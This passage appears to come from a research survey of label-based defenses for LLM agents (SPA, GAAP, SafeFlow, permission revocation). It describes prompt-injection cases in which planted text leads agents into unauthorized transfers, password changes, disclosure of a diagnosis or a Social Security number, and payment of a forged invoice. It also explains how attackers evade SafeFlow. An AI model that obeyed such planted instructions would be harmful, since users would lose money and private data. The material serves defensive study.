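SPA's planner writes the whole plan in one model call. A plan can retrieve stored results, call tools, query the quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. An interpreter follows the plan and can't add or reorder steps. Unlike CaMeL, which also plans in advance, SPA checks the labels across the whole plan before any tool runs and keeps them for later requests.

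The checker goes through the plan with a label ℓ(x) for every variable x. Like LLMbda, it also keeps a label for the current position in the program, called pc. A tool call with inputs x₁ to xₙ gets the label

pc ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

and the tool's policy has to accept that label. The tool's result gets the same label, joined with a fixed label for the data that the tool itself brings in.

Inside a branch, pc includes the label of the condition. If a plan buys a ticket only when a stranger's web page lists a price below $50, the purchase fails the check, even if the user specified everything else about it. The checker examines both branches, as a compiler does. For output to the user, SPA instead removes the forbidden items and shows the rest.

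SPA gives its planner only one attempt and shows it neither tool results nor refusals, so that an attacker can't steer revisions to the plan. Withholding refusals is probably stricter than necessary. Like a compiler's error messages, refusals reveal little about data the planner hasn't read, and explaining them helped Summers and colleagues' agent complete more tasks.

### SPA's test results

The SPA paper uses AgentDojo and a new version of it, AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. In one task, the user first asks about a networking event in the calendar and later for the invitees' email addresses. The attacker's text is in place before the first request. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, with 949 attack runs for each setup on AgentDojo. The completion rates in the table are for runs without attacks.

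| Setup | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo-MQ: tasks completed | AgentDojo-MQ: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| No label checks, planner reads stored contents | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

Planning in advance stopped nearly all the attacks even without label checks. The four that succeeded on AgentDojo were all on the same banking task. Three caused unauthorized transfers and one changed the password. Label checks stopped all four. On AgentDojo-MQ, an attack success rate of 0.2 percent corresponds to about two runs. AgentDojo counted two travel runs as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plans, so probably no attack got past the checks.

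These results are weak evidence about delayed attacks, though. Only 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded even when the planner could read stored contents, so the stock attack hardly tests the danger that hiding them should prevent. The paper acknowledges that the attack wasn't designed to test this. The stronger argument for SPA is that the invoice still has its label when it is retrieved, whatever the attacker wrote in it.

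The planner could usually find earlier results even when their contents were hidden. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4 percent of cases without label checks and 89.9 percent with them. Including cases where the earlier request had stored nothing lowers the rates to 80.1 and 73.4 percent.

SPA can also hide descriptions of installed tools, in case one of them is malicious. The planner then works with imaginary tools, which the software tries to match to real ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, and the agent completed at most 14.1 percent of tasks.

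### Why SPA rejects legitimate plans

Label checks stopped about 53 percent of the AgentDojo runs before any tool had run, usually because the plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that accepts only trusted input. The checks block the forged invoice for this reason, but they also block a genuine one.

SPA has no way to endorse data, so a user who has checked an invoice can't mark it as trusted. Its labels also cover whole variables, so the date of a stranger's email counts as untrusted along with the body. Each tool has one minimum level of trust for all its inputs. If the mail tool requires trusted input, the agent can't forward a stranger's email to Priya. Fides would allow this because it has separate rules for each argument.

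The paper suggests recovering some of the lost tasks with labels on single fields, separate rules for arguments, and limited endorsement. The first two would allow the forwarded email but wouldn't help with the invoice, because someone would still have to confirm the account number.

### GAAP

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, present GAAP, a system for personal assistants that protects only confidentiality. First released in April 2026, it keeps several records that last from one task to the next:

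- a store of private data, such as the user's passport number, in which each item's name is also its label;
- a table of permissions, each of which allows or forbids sending one item to one outside party;
- a log of every item the agent has sent out through GAAP, with the recipient and the time.

In GAAP, the model writes a plan that refers to private items by name, and an interpreter fills in the values and tracks their labels. If a call would send an item to a party the table doesn't cover, GAAP asks the user and can save the answer for next time.

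GAAP uses the log to track private data that comes back from someone it was disclosed to. In one example, an agent checks a user in for a flight, giving the airline the user's name and passport number. In a later task, the user asks the agent to email the confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may repeat the passport number, which the user could easily overlook. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in its log, adds the label "passport number" to whatever the airline returns, and checks whether the friend is allowed to receive the passport number.

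By default, GAAP labels a service's results as if they could contain anything the service has received. This would put far too many labels on some results, so developers can write short annotations for each tool. For instance, they can annotate a food-ordering service as one that may return the list of dishes but never the password.

GAAP makes unusually few assumptions about the model. Its attacker can read everything the model receives, choose everything the model writes, and control the outside services. The company that runs the model counts as an outside party, so GAAP needs permission before showing the model a private item. GAAP also allows for attacks in the user's prompt, because the permission table decides what data may leave regardless of the prompt.

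However, GAAP treats the prompt as public. The user has to write "given my age" instead of typing their age, or the model receives it without a check. Someone also has to write accurate annotations, and the user has to answer the permission requests sensibly. If the user approves a bad request and GAAP saves the answer, it will allow the same disclosure in every later task.

### GAAP's test results

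Stanley and colleagues ran seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. One attack made the agent call one of two tools depending on whether the user had diabetes, so that the choice revealed the diagnosis. Another told the agent to use the stored Social Security number whenever it needed the user's phone number. GAAP labels each item by its name in the store, so the swap didn't change the label. No attack extracted data from GAAP. Two other defenses, which rely on a model to judge each call or write the policy, each let five of the seven attacks succeed on some tasks.

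GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent. On AgentDyn, its completion rate was 10 percent lower. These tests assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so they show how planning affects task completion but not how refusals would affect it.

Unlike SPA, GAAP can plan in stages. A plan can end by passing chosen results to the model, which then writes the next plan. The labels of those results apply to every call in that next plan. Planning in stages lets the agent adapt somewhat, but instructions written too early still caused failures. In one task, the plan included an instruction never to repeat a purchase under any circumstances. When the shop asked for a one-time code and another attempt, the agent didn't try again.

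Over 100 tasks, the saved permissions reduced requests to the user from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. Eighty of these tasks were variations on the other 20, which made old permissions unusually easy to reuse. Across the two outside benchmarks, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much as the unprotected agent and took 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

GAAP wouldn't protect the user from the forged invoice. It might ask for permission to send the invoice's contents to the bank, and a user who wants to pay the bill would grant it. SPA has the opposite weakness in the airline example because it doesn't record what the agent has sent out. It protects the passport number in the confirmation only if a developer has given the airline's tool a strict enough label.

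| | SPA | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | confidentiality and integrity | confidentiality |
| Kept between tasks | results and their labels | private data, permissions and past disclosures |
| User's request | trusted | may contain an attack |
| Call that breaks a rule | rejects the whole plan | asks the user, or blocks the call if the user has already refused |
| Forged invoice | rejects the payment | can't detect the wrong account |

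Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects integrity.

### Labels between agents

An agent can also pass on data by messaging another agent. Suppose Alex's assistant has read Priya's sales preview and Vera's email, and asks a writing agent to draft a note about sales. The writing agent has read nothing else, so its context label is still "trusted, public". If the request arrives as plain text with no label, the writing agent can send the draft to Marco. If it arrives with the label "untrusted, {Alex}", the writing agent's software can join that label to its own, as the agents in Gregory and colleagues' simulator do. The confidentiality rule then blocks the email to Marco.

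For this to work, the sender's software, not the model, has to attach the label. The receiver's software has to trust the sender and interpret the label the same way. One company can arrange this for its own agents, but two companies may not have compatible labels or any reason to trust each other's. Ouyang and Hou treat messages from agents on systems they don't control as external text, like a web page. This protects the receiver against planted instructions, but it can't make the other company's agent respect the restriction on Priya's figures. So before the message leaves, the sender has to check whether the other company is allowed to receive it.

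The dual-model pattern also extends to several agents. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, in which agents send each other trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels, so the receiving planner gets the instructions without reading the data.

### SafeFlow

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, consider harmful tasks that several agents carry out in harmless-looking pieces. For example, one agent reads a configuration file, another extracts an access token from it, and a third emails the token to an outsider. (Their system is unrelated to *SAFEFLOW* (2025), which uses classical secrecy levels.)

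SafeFlow's labels describe risks instead of readers. The standard set has seven, including "credential access" and "external send". The system works as follows:

1. A language model, together with simple rules about words and tools, assigns risk labels to the user's request.
2. A model divides the task among the agents. Code then builds a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls, and copies the labels along its links.
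3. For each step, a model collects the relevant evidence from messages and tool records and enters it in a fixed format.
4. Code holds back actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to an outsider.
5. Code checks the whole graph against fixed rules. It releases an action only if the task requires it, its target is authorized, and no forbidden path leads to it.

In tests on 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3 to 12.7 percent. The best of three other defenses reduced it to 27.5 percent. SafeFlow completed 90.6 percent of the harmless tasks, compared with about 95 percent for agents with no defense. When only three of the seven labels could pass from one agent to another, the attack success rate rose to 22.8 percent, so passing labels between agents provides much of the protection.

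The model's involvement weakens the guarantee. Dai and colleagues describe their system as conditionally deterministic. Given the same records from the model, the code always reaches the same decision. But if the model doesn't recognize that a request involves credentials, the label never enters the graph, and the rule has nothing to match. A missing link in the graph can also keep the rule from matching. When attackers hid the evidence or split it among more agents, their average success rate rose to 22.7 percent. A false claim of authorization, planted in text that the model reads in step 3, raised the rate from 12.7 to 15.4 percent.

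Fides' labels don't depend on how a model interprets the text, but they can't stop a user who asks for something harmful, because the user's request counts as trusted. Several of SafeFlow's benchmarks contain such requests. SafeFlow is best understood as a detector that examines the whole workflow, and its error rate has to be measured like any other detector's.

### What happens when a permission is withdrawn

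Suppose Priya lets Marco read her sales preview on Monday and withdraws permission on Wednesday. According to Zhou and Zhang, the effect of a withdrawal depends on how far the data has already spread.

| Where the data is on Wednesday | What the withdrawal can still do |
|---|---|
| only in the original email | block future reads |
| in an agent's notes and summaries | restrict their use and release, if the software knows where they came from |
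| in a request that another service is processing | stop it only if that service can cancel it |
| in Marco's hands | nothing |

The withdrawal prevents the agent from retrying a request that timed out, but the original request may have gone through, and only the other service can confirm whether it did.

Notes and summaries need a list of their sources, because a stored list of readers can go out of date. A summary based on Priya's preview and a team agenda might have the label {Alex, Priya, Marco}. After Wednesday, the label should be {Alex, Priya}, but the old label doesn't show that the summary draws on the preview. With a list of sources, the software can look up each source's current readers and compute the intersection at every check. ClawMMU keeps such a list. When an owner discovers that a source is malicious and revokes it, ClawMMU uses the list to invalidate everything derived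 from that source.

Existing memory systems often fail at the simpler task of keeping outdated facts out of use. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) examined five systems that mark an outdated fact as invalid but don't delete it. None enforced the mark by default. The revoked fact ranked above its replacement in the results, and agents acted on it. Backups can cause the same error, so *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends applying the current permissions whenever someone restores an old copy.

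A user may want to delete data altogether, which is difficult because assistants keep the same information in several places and forms, such as a conversation, a summary and a saved fact (*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, 2026). *Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes encrypting each memory with a key computed from the keys of the memories it came from. Erasing a source's key then makes everything derived from that source unreadable.

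The drawback is that a typical summary has many sources. If an agent's summaries each draw on more than a hundred turns of conversation, forgetting 1 percent of the turns erases 74.8 percent of the derived memories. (A summary of 137 turns has a 0.99¹³⁷, or about 25 percent, chance of surviving.) In Marco's case, erasing the summary would be excessive because Alex and Priya may still read it, and changing its label is enough.

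A system also has to trace permissions that agents pass to one another back to their source. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), withdrawing one permission cancels another that depends on it, but the agent remains authorized because of two others. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar rule in their system VERA, where an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization is still valid. Ordinary code should keep these records, because the language model Gemma made errors in 55 of 64 episodes when it maintained them in the ResidualAuth tests.

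In GAAP, the user can withdraw a permission at any time, which blocks further disclosures to that party. The log lists each item already disclosed, its recipient and the time, so the user at least knows whom to ask to delete it.
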